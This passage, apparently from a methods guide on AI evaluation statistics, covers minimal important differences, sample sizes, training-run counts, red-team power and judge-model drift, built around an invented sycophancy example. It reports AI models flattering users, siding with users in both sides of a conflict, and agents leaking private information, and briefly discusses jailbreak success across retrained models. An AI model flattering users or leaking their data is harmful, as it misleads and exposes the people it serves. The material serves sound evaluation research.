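Suppose the invented developer's model has 10,000 conversations a day in which a user describes a risky plan, and one in 500 severely flattering replies leads to serious harm. Lowering the rate of severe flattery by one percentage point would prevent 36,500 such replies and 73 harmful events a year. If the developer would retrain the model to prevent ten harmful events a year, the MID is about 0.14 percentage points. A suite of 100 scenarios is far too small to detect that change, because a measured rate of 10% would have a standard error of 3 percentage points.

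The developer's safety staff would probably choose this threshold, though a regulator has a good claim to choose it when the people harmed aren't the developer's customers. The calculation's weak point is the chance of harm, which is usually a guess. If the true figure is one in 5,000, the MID is ten times as large. The rate of flattery in a test designed to provoke it can also be very different from the rate in ordinary use. The calculation also ignores the mild flattery that most users encounter.

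The 1989 definition of the minimal important difference (MID) required a difference large enough to change a patient's treatment. The equivalent here is a difference large enough to change a decision to release a model. The people who approve releases would choose this threshold. They could state beforehand what increase in flattery would make them delay a launch, or the developer could measure the score differences in past cases where it held back or withdrew a model. A withdrawal gives only an upper limit on the threshold, because smaller differences may also have mattered. Past decisions also reflect deadlines and competition, not only harm to users. If the decision-makers had seen the flattery scores, their decision is not an independent check on those scores.

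The same circularity rules out using a second language model with the same rubric as an anchor. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a more independent questionnaire for rating conversations, refined in three studies with human raters. Its ratings distinguished chatbots set up to be highly sycophantic from those set up to be less so, including when three language models did the rating. A developer could check its flattery score against this scale, but someone would still have to decide how many points on the scale matter.

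Medical researchers also commonly ask experts to agree on a figure, which is called the *Delphi method*. Experts can say what they would value, but they may be wrong about what a change does to users. When Conlon and Schwardmann described their experiment to 249 researchers, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would polarise decisions, the opposite of what happened.

### An invented panel of readers

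Suppose the developer chooses blinded readers. It has 100 pairs of checkpoints from past projects, each with an older model and a retrained version. Every model has a score on the same 100 flattery scenarios. For each pair, three readers see conversations from 20 scenarios and agree on a verdict without knowing the scores or which model is newer.

In 20 pairs, the readers find the newer model more flattering. The developer sets these aside to calculate a separate threshold for deterioration. The other 80 look like this:

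| Readers' verdict on the newer model (invented) | Pairs | Average fall in flattery score |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 40 | 0.1 |
| Slightly less flattering | 30 | 0.6 |
| Much less flattering | 10 | 1.5 |

The correlation between verdicts and score changes is 0.66, well above 0.3. The MID is the gap between the "slightly less" and "same" groups, 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points. The calculation leaves out the ten pairs with a large difference, although their much higher average is reassuring.

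The developer's drop of 0.4 is therefore larger than the minimal detectable change of 0.35 but smaller than the minimal important difference of 0.5. The evaluation is precise enough to detect the smallest change that matters, which is not always true of measures used in medicine. Rai and colleagues cite a study of an osteoarthritis questionnaire whose sections had smallest detectable changes of 0.75 to 0.96 on a 10-point scale and smallest important changes of 0.51 to 1.33, so at least one section could miss an important change.

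Other methods would have given other thresholds:

| Method (invented example) | Threshold in points | Does a drop of 0.4 reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the "slightly less" group | 0.60 | No |
| Gap from the "same" group | 0.50 | No |
| Best dividing point, if both groups have the same symmetrical distribution | 0.35 | Yes |
| Half a standard deviation of single scores | 0.98 | No |
| 0.2 standard deviations of single scores | 0.39 | Yes |
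| One SEM | 0.13 | Yes |

A developer that calculated all six could pick whichever suited it, so it should choose the method before the readers start. The gap from the "same" group is a good default because it removes any drift in the scores that readers don't notice. In this example, the dividing point equals the minimal detectable change only by coincidence.

The MID has its own margin of error. If the score changes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.26 to 0.74. The drop of 0.4 lies inside this interval, so the panel can't firmly establish that the drop is too small to notice. More pairs would narrow the interval. If the same checkpoint appears in several pairs, the uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests.

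The number of conversations readers see also affects the result. Even if the newer model's true average is 0.5 points lower, chance would make it look more flattering than the older one in about 17% of samples of ten scenarios and about 9% of samples of 20. Readers who see very few conversations would therefore often give the wrong verdict, which would weaken the correlation between their verdicts and the score.

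A change below this threshold may still be important. *Is a Mean Difference of 0.46 Relevant?* (2023) based a threshold for ratings of how attractive websites look on the smallest difference users notice. It reports that users notice differences of 0.46 or more, but cautions that this figure may be an overestimate, so they may notice smaller differences too. Even praise that readers don't notice could influence someone's decisions.

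### Matching the anchor to the claim

The readers in the example compared models because the developer's claim is about a model's average score. If they had compared single replies instead, they might have found that a reply that seemed slightly less flattering scored 2 points lower on average. A 2-point threshold would be sensible for one conversation but far too large for the suite score, because the old model's average of 3.2 can fall by only 2.2 points before reaching the bottom of the scale.

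The opposite mistake is to apply the threshold of 0.5 to single conversations. The same model's scores on two runs of a scenario typically differ by more than that, so the developer would find "important" changes in a model that hadn't changed. In medicine, Rai and colleagues note that a change may have to be larger to count as important for an individual patient than for a group average. In the breast cancer study, the MID for improved role function was 15 points for change within a group of patients but 7 points for a difference between groups.

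The rate of severe flattery needs its own anchor. The MID of 0.5, like any threshold in points, also applies only to the panel's mix of scenarios. Adding the 100 unit conversions to the suite would halve it to 0.25.

### The margins that AI papers use

In psychology and computer science, researchers usually call the MID the *smallest effect size of interest*. They need one as the margin for an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to be negligible. Few of them explain how they chose it. *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?* (Riesthuis and Cribbie, 2025) cites a review of 122 psychological studies with equivalence tests, of which only 23 justified their margin.

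Some AI papers of 2026 do give reasons, although none of the following three used an anchor.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how far the answers of ten models departed from an expert's answer. Two models did much better than the other eight. The researchers wanted to show that the eight were practically the same, and set the margin for this test at 5 percentage points. They argued that a 5-point difference was negligible for someone choosing a model because it was an order of magnitude smaller than the gap of 30 to 48 points between the two groups. They repeated the test with margins of 3 and 7 points.

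That reasoning at least refers to a decision. But the gap on specialist knowledge questions was only 19 points, about four times the margin. More importantly, the argument depends on which models happened to be in the study. Without the two best models, there would have been no large gap to compare with, but a 5-point difference would have mattered just as much to users.

Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, wanted to show that their small model was as good as a larger one at adjusting the sound of a recording. Eleven listeners rated both models on a five-point scale, and the researchers set the equivalence margin at 0.25 points. They justified this margin as stricter than half a standard deviation, which was 0.44 points. The 90% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, so the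 models counted as equivalent, but they wouldn't have with a margin of 0.2. The study didn't ask listeners anything that could have helped to settle which margin was right, such as whether they would mind switching models.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) used a margin of 0.2 standard deviations to compare exam questions written by language models with official ones, as graded by two judge models. An chose this margin because researchers conventionally regard smaller differences as trivial, and because a margin of 0.1 would have required impractically large samples. The sample size a study needs has no bearing on whether a difference matters to students.

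A margin set in standard deviations also depends on the judge. The official questions' overall quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.27 points with one of An's judges and 0.49 with the other. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 0.05 points for the first judge and 0.10 for the second, so the same difference in points could count as negligible with one judge but not with the other.

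*What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate people in experiments, sets a better standard, in which researchers base the margin on the intended use and fix it in advance in the original units. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering models that use software tools, a reviewer proposed a margin of 7 percentage points after the results were known. The paper reports the outcome but labels it exploratory and states that nobody had established that 7 points is negligible.

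A researcher without a defensible margin can still report how large the effect might be. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report on their own computation, gives the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does something similar and calls the results "exclusion bounds" because they rule out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. If the invented developer had no panel of readers, it could use the standard error of 0.18 to report that the true fall in flattery is probably no more than 0.7 points, and let the report's readers judge whether a fall that large would matter to them.

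## Planning how many scenarios, rollouts and training runs are needed

The invented developer ran 100 scenarios because it happened to have 100, and the drop of 0.4 it measured only just exceeded the minimal detectable change of 0.35. For its next study, it can first choose the size of change it wants to detect, then calculate how much data it needs.

### Which difference to plan for

Clinical researchers call the size they plan for the *target difference*. The medical statistician Stephen Senn (2025), in *Delta Force*, lists four things people mean by it and rejects the first three:

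1. The difference they would like to observe. Even if the true difference is exactly this large, the measured one will fall short of it half the time.
2. The difference they would like to prove. This needs a confidence interval that lies wholly above the target, which an ordinary sample-size calculation doesn't provide for.
3. The difference they believe exists. Small differences need large studies, so a drug company would spend the most on the drugs it thought least promising.
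4. The difference they would not like to miss.

The fourth meaning leads to a larger number than many people expect. Senn's example is an asthma trial that measures how much air patients can breathe out in one second. With a standard deviation of 450 ml and a target of 200 ml, the trial needs about 80 patients in each group. Any measured difference above roughly 140 ml would then be statistically significant, and a drug with an effect of that size may well be worth having. The difference a researcher would be happy to find is therefore smaller than the one they would not like to miss, and only the second belongs in the calculation. *Relevant significance?* warns against confusing the two. If a trial has 80% power for its target but the researchers also require the measured difference to reach that target, their chance of success falls to 50%.

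*DELTA2 guidance on choosing the target difference* (Cook, Julious and colleagues, 2018) gives British trial researchers more practical advice. At least one group with a stake in the result, such as patients or doctors, should consider the target important. The target may be larger than the smallest important difference if a larger effect is realistic, or if nobody would change their practice for less. To find out what is important, Cook and colleagues recommend anchors or people's opinions, and they rule out thresholds based on the spread of scores. In published trials, the target often seems to have been set to fit the budget. They consider pilot trials too small to show what effect is realistic, but useful for estimating the standard deviation.

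The invented developer plans for a drop of 0.4, slightly below its minimal important difference (MID) of 0.5, because the panel of readers left the MID uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.74. Its first study also measured a drop of 0.4, but that would be a poor reason to choose the number, because it would amount to using Senn's third meaning.

### From the target to the number of scenarios

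For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error must be no larger than the target difference divided by 2.8. A measured difference counts as detected if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Measured differences scatter around the true difference, and 80% of them land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero to be detected 80% of the time.

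A target of 0.4 requires a standard error of 0.143. When two fixed checkpoints go through the same scenarios once each, the difference between their scores in a scenario has a variance of 3.22, as the noise study showed. The number of scenarios is then:

n = 2.8² × variance of the differences / target² = 7.84 × 3.22 / 0.16 = 157.8

The developer needs 158 scenarios for an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 0.4. Its existing 100 scenarios gave it only a 61% chance of detecting a drop that size, and an 80% chance only if the drop was 0.5. The minimal detectable change of 0.35 would be a bad planning target, because a true drop of that size goes undetected half the time.

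The target affects the number of scenarios needed more than any other input to the formula. Halving it to 0.2 quadruples the requirement to 632 scenarios, and planning for 0.26, the low end of the panel's interval, would take 374. Cook and colleagues recommend recalculating with other plausible inputs. Messing thought projections from a small noise study could be off by 20% to 30%. If the variance turned out 30% higher than estimated, the developer would need 206 scenarios instead of 158, so it is probably sensible to plan for about 200.

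### New scenarios or more rollouts of the old ones

Much of this arithmetic reached AI evaluation through an Anthropic paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats test questions as a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question. The flattery study already pairs its scores this way. If it used different scenarios for each model, it would need 379 per model.

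Miller's sample-size formula also covers repeated runs. In the notation of the flattery example, with R rollouts per scenario from each model, it becomes:

n = 7.84 × (0.72 + 2.50 / R) / target²

The 0.72 is the scenario-by-model variance, counted once for each model, and more rollouts don't reduce it. The 2.50 is the rollout and regrading variance, also counted twice. For a target of 0.4:

| Rollouts per scenario from each model (invented example) | Scenarios needed | Total rollouts per model |
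|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 158 |
| 2 | 97 | 194 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 |
| 10 | 48 | 480 |
| Unlimited | 36 | – |

Adding new scenarios always takes fewer rollouts to reach a target than repeating existing ones. Repeats make sense when good scenarios are hard to write. The developer in the example could run its existing 100 scenarios twice, which would just meet the target. After about five rollouts per scenario, further repeats help little.

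Miller's illustration uses right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of a model's average by a third, asking it six times cuts it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. In a second illustration, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, which has encouraged a rule of thumb of 1,000. Miller's formula is correct, but with the assumed correlation of 0.5, the variance of the differences is 1/12 rather than 1/9, so the answer should be about 730.

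Lowering the model's temperature to avoid running repeats can increase the variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with varying degrees of confidence. At a temperature of zero, its expected score on each question becomes either 0 or 1, so the variance between questions triples.

Detecting a 2-point fall on a single flattery scenario takes five rollouts from each model, or about ten if the scenario's scores lie in the noisy middle of the scale. *The Instability of Safety* found that, for one small Llama model, a single response per request matched the majority verdict of 20 responses 92.5% of the time, and three responses raised this to 95%.

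Having the judge grade each transcript twice is a weaker option. In the invented example, it would reduce the number of scenarios needed only from 158 to 146, because the judge's grades for the same transcript vary little. Adding a different judge is much more useful, because it can reveal a bias towards one of the models, which the formula leaves out.

### How many training runs

A claim about the training recipe must also account for variation between training seeds. The squared standard error can be at most 0.0204 (0.143 squared). With one training run per recipe, seed variation alone contributes 2 × 0.04 = 0.08, almost four times that limit, so the developer can't reach 80% power with any number of scenarios. Two or three runs per recipe aren't enough either.

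| Training runs per recipe (invented example) | Scenarios needed, normal formula | Total rollouts | Scenarios needed, corrected for few runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Impossible | – | Impossible |
| 4 | About 3,300 | About 26,000 | Impossible |
| 5 | 277 | 2,770 | Impossible |
| 6 | 161 | 1,932 | About 360 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,600 | About 140 |
| 12 | 68 | 1,632 | About 80 |

The last column is there because the normal formula overstates power when the developer has to estimate the seed variance from the same few runs. With five runs per recipe, a *t-test*, which allows for that uncertainty, has only about 70% power when the normal formula gives 80%. For 80% power, the standard error would have to be the target divided by 3.2, or 0.125. The training seeds alone contribute 0.126, so five runs are slightly too few, however many scenarios the developer adds. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks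 Reliable?* (2026), which tests benchmarks for a tool that researchers use to interpret neural networks, also uses a t-test because it estimates noise from five reruns. This raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78.

The best number of training runs depends on how much a run costs relative to a rollout. In this example, if a run costs as much as 1,000 rollouts, six runs per recipe are cheapest, by a small margin over seven. If a run costs as much as 100 rollouts, eight are cheapest.

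Evaluating real training methods can take far more runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, calculates that it takes 16 runs per configuration to confirm a 5-point improvement and about 100 to confirm a 2-point improvement. Many published gains are no larger than 2 points. The calculation uses the standard deviation between whole training runs, not between prompts within one run.

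These budgets are rough. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated that comparing speech models' fairness to different groups would take between one and 94 runs, depending on the group and the measure. It estimated the spread from six runs, so it describes the figures as reliable only to an order of magnitude and 94 as more runs than anyone will train.

*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) found that simple confidence intervals that ignore variation between seeds were far too narrow whenever the seed affected the results. Its case study compared two methods for training image models, with two runs of each, and an equivalence test could not establish that the methods were practically the same.

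What a new seed tests also depends on which stage of training is repeated. Chang and colleagues repeated safety training on copies of the same base model and found that the copies failed on nearly the same jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), with a correlation of 0.984. When they also changed the pretraining run, the correlation fell to 0.811. The attack template that worked best on one model also worked best on the other in 67% of pairs that shared a base model, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining runs. Eight retrainings of one base model therefore support a claim about the recipe only on that base model. A developer who expects the recipe to work on next year's model should spend part of the budget on other base models.

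### Showing that a change exceeds the MID

All these calculations are for detecting any fall in flattery. To show that flattery fell by more than the MID of 0.5, the whole 95% confidence interval must lie above 0.5. With the same standard error of 0.143, the true fall would have to be about 0.9 (0.5 + 2.8 × 0.143) for the study to succeed 80% of the time. If the true fall were exactly 0.5, the study would succeed only 2.5% of the time, however large the study is.

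This is the second of Senn's four meanings, which Senn calls hopeless in clinical trials. That is too harsh for AI evaluations, at least when the claim is about two checkpoints. If the true fall is 0.6, showing that it exceeds 0.5 would take about 2,500 scenarios, which is expensive but possible. Showing the same for a training recipe would be hopeless, because it would take at least 63 training runs per recipe.

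### Rare behaviours

An average flattery score uses information from every conversation. A rate of rare, severe behaviour depends on a handful of them, and the sample sizes grow accordingly. For separate samples from two models, the formula is:

n per model = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Halving the rate of severe flattery from 10% to 5% would be detectable with about 430 rollouts per model. But the developer's calculation of harmful events led to an MID of about 0.14 percentage points, and detecting a fall that small from a rate of 10% would take more than 700,000 rollouts per model. No one will run that study. The developer can look for a larger fall, or use harder scenarios in which the difference between the models is bigger.

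Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the statistical power of eight widely used safety test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts. If a model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts and its successor on 0.5%, the suites would detect the improvement with a probability of 15% to 59%. The probability is 23% for AdvBench and 19% for HarmBench, two of the most cited suites. For 80% power, a developer needs about 4,670 prompts per model.

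Those percentages are slightly generous. They match a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and needs 3,679 prompts. With the usual two-sided test, the range would be roughly 10% to 47%. Kaur also assumes separate samples for the two models. If both models were tested on the same prompts and the new one failed only where the old one had, around 1,600 prompts would be enough, but that is the best possible case. The 1% rate is assumed, not measured, and one of the eight suites tests for excessive refusals, so the figures reflect the suites' sample sizes more than their quality.

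Comparing two models is harder than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in 300 independent trials is just under 5%, so a clean result is good evidence that the rate is below about 1%. By the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit after n clean trials is roughly 3/n, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean trials. Seven of Kaur's eight suites are large enough to support a 1% limit, though none can reliably detect a halving of the rate.

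A model with a true rate of 0.5% would produce no events in 300 trials 22% of the time, and a model with a rate of 1% would do so 5% of the time. Zero events in 300 trials therefore doesn't show that the rate is zero or that the model has improved. The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

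Besides running more prompts, a developer can get stronger evidence from a red-team campaign. Kaur imagines one that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. When the question is whether the harm rate is 0.1% or 0.05%, shifting the odds that much takes 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. But a campaign that succeeds against almost every model, safe or not, provides little evidence when it fails once. A developer can tell which kind of campaign it has only by trying it on a model known to misbehave, and ideally on an acceptable one too.

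### When scenarios come in families

The formulas assume that scenarios are independent, but a language model asked for 158 of them will often produce variations on a few themes. If retraining stops flattery about business plans, scores on all ten scenarios about business plans will improve together, so those scenarios provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for how much scores in the same group vary together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, while on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

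For planning, Kaur uses the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of scenarios in a family and ρ is the correlation within families. With ten scenarios per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the developer needs 300 scenarios instead of 158. Because the comparison is paired, ρ should be the correlation between the *changes* in score. A family in which both models flatter heavily does not increase the design effect if the changes within it are uncorrelated.

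Several rollouts of one scenario also form a family. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. Readers can't work out from those numbers what share of *responses* were harmful, which is what matters to users. The problem is worse in an adaptive campaign, because a red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last, has completed only one trial.

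In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) compared how much four chatbots protect users' self-image in the public app and through the developer interface. Their power analysis called for 796 prompts per condition to distinguish a rate of 50% from 57%, and they used 1,000. They sent each prompt to the app three times but grouped the answers by prompt in the analysis, so they didn't treat the 3,000 answers as independent observations. Some of the differences were much larger than 7 points. DeepSeek took the user's side in both versions of a conflict 43% of the time in the app and 82% through the developer interface.

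Publishing the smallest effect a study could detect helps readers interpret results that aren't significant. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether AI agents that operate a user's apps reveal private information to the wrong people. It reports a smallest detectable difference of 11.7 percentage points for its main study of 117 scenarios and 17.2 points for a follow-up with 50. It treats comparisons within smaller groups of scenarios as descriptive, and it doesn't present non-significant differences as evidence that two conditions are the same.

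The reported detectable differences are probably too small, however, because they match a formula for comparing one sample with a known rate. For two independent groups of 117, the detectable difference would be about 16 points. All agents faced the same scenarios, which should lower that figure, but the 117 scenarios were developed from only 28 hand-written seeds, which should raise it. None of this affects the main finding, since leakage ranged from 14% to 98% across the 15 agents.

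### Statistical models for small or nested data

When rollouts are grouped into scenarios and scenarios into families, evaluators can model all the layers at once. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, recommends this approach. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on the benchmark's own questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. In the flattery example, a developer who cared only about its own scenarios could reach the target with 123 of them instead of 158.

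They use a *generalized linear mixed model*, a regression that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. They tested it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages and had narrower confidence intervals, but the method requires more assumptions about the data.

The method also shows whether a larger budget is better spent on new questions or on repeating existing ones. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. In the first set, which asks about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. In the second, which asks whether arguments are valid, scores differed less between questions, but the models' answers to the same question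 varied more. Adding questions would therefore help more with the first set, and repeating questions would help more with the second.

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute take a Bayesian approach to evaluations with very few data points. Data can be scarce because running one task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars, and they consider t-tests unreliable with fewer than 20 to 30 results per group. Their hierarchical models steady the estimates for small groups and stop large groups from dominating the overall estimate. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 47% of 1,257 coding questions right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, which mostly reflects the reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the coding and reasoning scores.

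One of their rules treats two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This is risky with small samples, because a model tested on only a few tasks has a very wide interval, which can easily contain a narrow one. Two models can then be judged equivalent only because one of them has too little data. Using an equivalence margin fixed in advance avoids this problem.

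Bayesian models also need a *prior*, a statement of which values are plausible before seeing the data, and the prior strongly influences the result when there are few data. If the invented developer could do only two training runs per recipe, its conclusion would depend heavily on what it assumed about the variation between runs. It could base that assumption on earlier recipes it had trained several times, then repeat the analysis with twice the assumed variance to see whether the conclusion holds.

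## Checking that the judge has not changed instead of the model

More data averages out a judge's random noise but doesn't reduce its systematic errors. If the judge scores blunt answers half a point lower than people would, and retraining has made the model blunt, the average falls by half a point whether the suite has 100 scenarios or 10,000.

An error that shifts both models' scores equally cancels out in the comparison, so the dangerous errors are those that affect only one model's scores. These can arise if the judge's version changes between the two measurements, if the judge responds differently to the two models' styles, or if the rubric misses part of the trait.

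### A new version of the judge

People often assume that newer judges are stricter. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested this with three pairs of successive open-weight models, which scored the same machine-learning research proposals. It distinguishes three ways in which a judge can change:

| What changes | How it shows | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Scores move up or down together and the ranking mostly survives | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations | Convert the old scores |
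| Order | Items change places more than they do when one judge grades them twice | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Regrade everything or keep the old judge |
| Resolution | Most scores land on one value | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

The average score barely shows the Gemma change. The new version was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the weakest third of proposals and more lenient by 0.43 on the strongest third, which left an overall shift of 0.11 that could be chance. A straight-line conversion fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how far individual scores moved, even though the pattern looks partly like a stretched scale, which a conversion formula could undo.

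A developer who read a few of the judge's explanations would not have noticed the Mistral failure. The new version still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Only its final scores for the proposals had stopped varying. On code reviews, it still told good work from bad.

The direction of these shifts was also unpredictable. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model. The paper also cites an earlier audit of judge upgrades, in which Qwen3 judges became clearly more accurate between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but MiniMax judges did not from one release to the next.

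A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would be about 0.6 points on the invented flattery scale, more than the minimal important difference (MID) of 0.5. Research proposals are not flattery transcripts, so this is a rough guide, but it suggests that a routine judge upgrade can move an unchanged model's score by more than the MID.

### Freezing the judge and regrading old transcripts

The simplest protection is to use one frozen judge for both models. The developer can store the files of an open-weight judge. It can also request a dated version of a commercial judge, but it can't check that the provider hasn't changed the weights.

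A judge's ratings can also depend on how the model is run and prompted. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, had language models rate depression from interview transcripts and decide who screened positive. Running one of the models as a compressed file with different software changed a median of 21% of those decisions. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people who screened positive by a median of 21 percentage points.

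If the provider retires the judge, the developer should regrade the old model's saved transcripts with the new judge. Suppose the invented developer's old model averaged 3.2 under the old judge and the retrained model averaged 2.8 under the new one. If the new judge gives the old model's transcripts an average of 2.9, then 0.3 points of the apparent 0.4-point drop came from the change of judge and only 0.1 from the change in the model. Regrading takes 100 judge calls and no new rollouts.

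The transcripts used to set the thresholds need regrading as well, because the MID of 0.5 is in the old judge's points. The panel of readers compared 100 pairs of checkpoints on 100 scenarios each, so up to 20,000 transcripts would need new scores, but the readers' verdicts remain valid.

The judge can grade a fixed reference set of saved transcripts, drawn from across the whole scale, at every evaluation to reveal unannounced changes in the judge. With 50 transcripts graded once per evaluation, the invented developer could detect a shift of about 0.2 points in their average score, or about 0.09 points if each transcript is graded five times.

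*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes an audit of this kind, with 48 reference items and about 200 gradings. The developer asks these questions in order:

1. Do more than half of the new judge's scores land on one value, or does it barely separate items known to be good from items known to be bad? If so, the developer should not use it.
2. Do the two versions' rankings differ more than either version's ranking differs from its own second attempt? If so, the developer should regrade everything or keep the old judge.
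3. Do more than 10% of items cross the cut-off? If so, the developer should convert the old scores.

The researchers chose these limits after seeing much of their data. Under the second test, all three open-weight upgrades changed the ranking, including the Qwen upgrade, which the paper treats mainly as a change of origin. A developer that still has its transcripts should therefore regrade them rather than convert old scores.

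The reference items should also come from the developer's own suite. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the specially constructed reference set but 0.11 on the other proposals, while GPT-5.5's was 0.45 on the reference set and 0.73 on the others.

### A judge that reads two styles differently

Freezing the judge doesn't help if it treats the two models differently. For a yes-or-no verdict, such as whether a transcript contains severe flattery, a judge's *sensitivity* is the share of severely flattering transcripts that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of the others that it doesn't flag.

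In a separate invented case, both models flatter severely in 20% of conversations. The judge detects 85% of the old model's flattery, which is effusive, but only 65% of the retrained model's, which is drier.

| Invented case | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 20% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Rate of correct flags | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Rate of false alarms | 0.8% | 0.8% |
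| Observed rate | 17.8% | 13.8% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Corrected with the old model's error rates | 20.0% | 15.2% |

The observed rate falls by 4 points although the behaviour hasn't changed. With about 1,300 rollouts per model, the developer would have an 80% chance of finding this false improvement statistically significant.

Epidemiologists have long used the Rogan-Gladen correction for imperfect medical tests:

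corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the retrained model this gives (0.138 − 0.01) / 0.64, or 20%. To find the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of transcripts from each model. If they label only the old model's transcripts and reuse its error rates, the retrained model's corrected rate is 0.128 / 0.84, or 15.2%. That is an apparent fall of 4.8 points when the true rate has not changed, which is a larger error than the 4-point fall in the uncorrected rates.

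The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Even when the judge has the same error rates on both models, the observed difference is J times the true one, so with a J of 0.84, a real fall of 10 points appears as a fall of 8.4.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data how badly a correction that uses shared error rates can mislead. Two judges marked the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put it 12 to 13 points behind, and the correction put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers. One had a J of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.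 The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

No formula can make the comparison reliable when the judge is this poor. Using separate error rates for each model avoided the confident mistake, but the interval for that judge ran from −64 to +53 points. Another method that uses separate labels for each model got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points.

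Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. A clear difference is a reason to doubt the judge, but the absence of one doesn't show that the judge treats both models alike. In mathematics, the difference in J could have been chance for both judges, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind the other model when the two were almost equally accurate.

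The judge's error rates can also differ between two models when J is the same. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 for the first model, and 0.75 and 1.00 for the second, so that J is 0.75 for both. If both models flatter severely 20% of the time, using the first model's error rates to correct both results would make the rate appear to fall by 13 points. The developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

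### Correcting an average with a few human labels

The invented developer's main measure is an average score, for which sensitivity and specificity aren't defined. *Prediction-powered inference* works for averages as well as rates. People score a random sample of the scenarios for both models, and their scores show how far the judge misstates the change:

corrected fall = people's fall in the sample + λ × (judge's fall in all scenarios − judge's fall in the sample)

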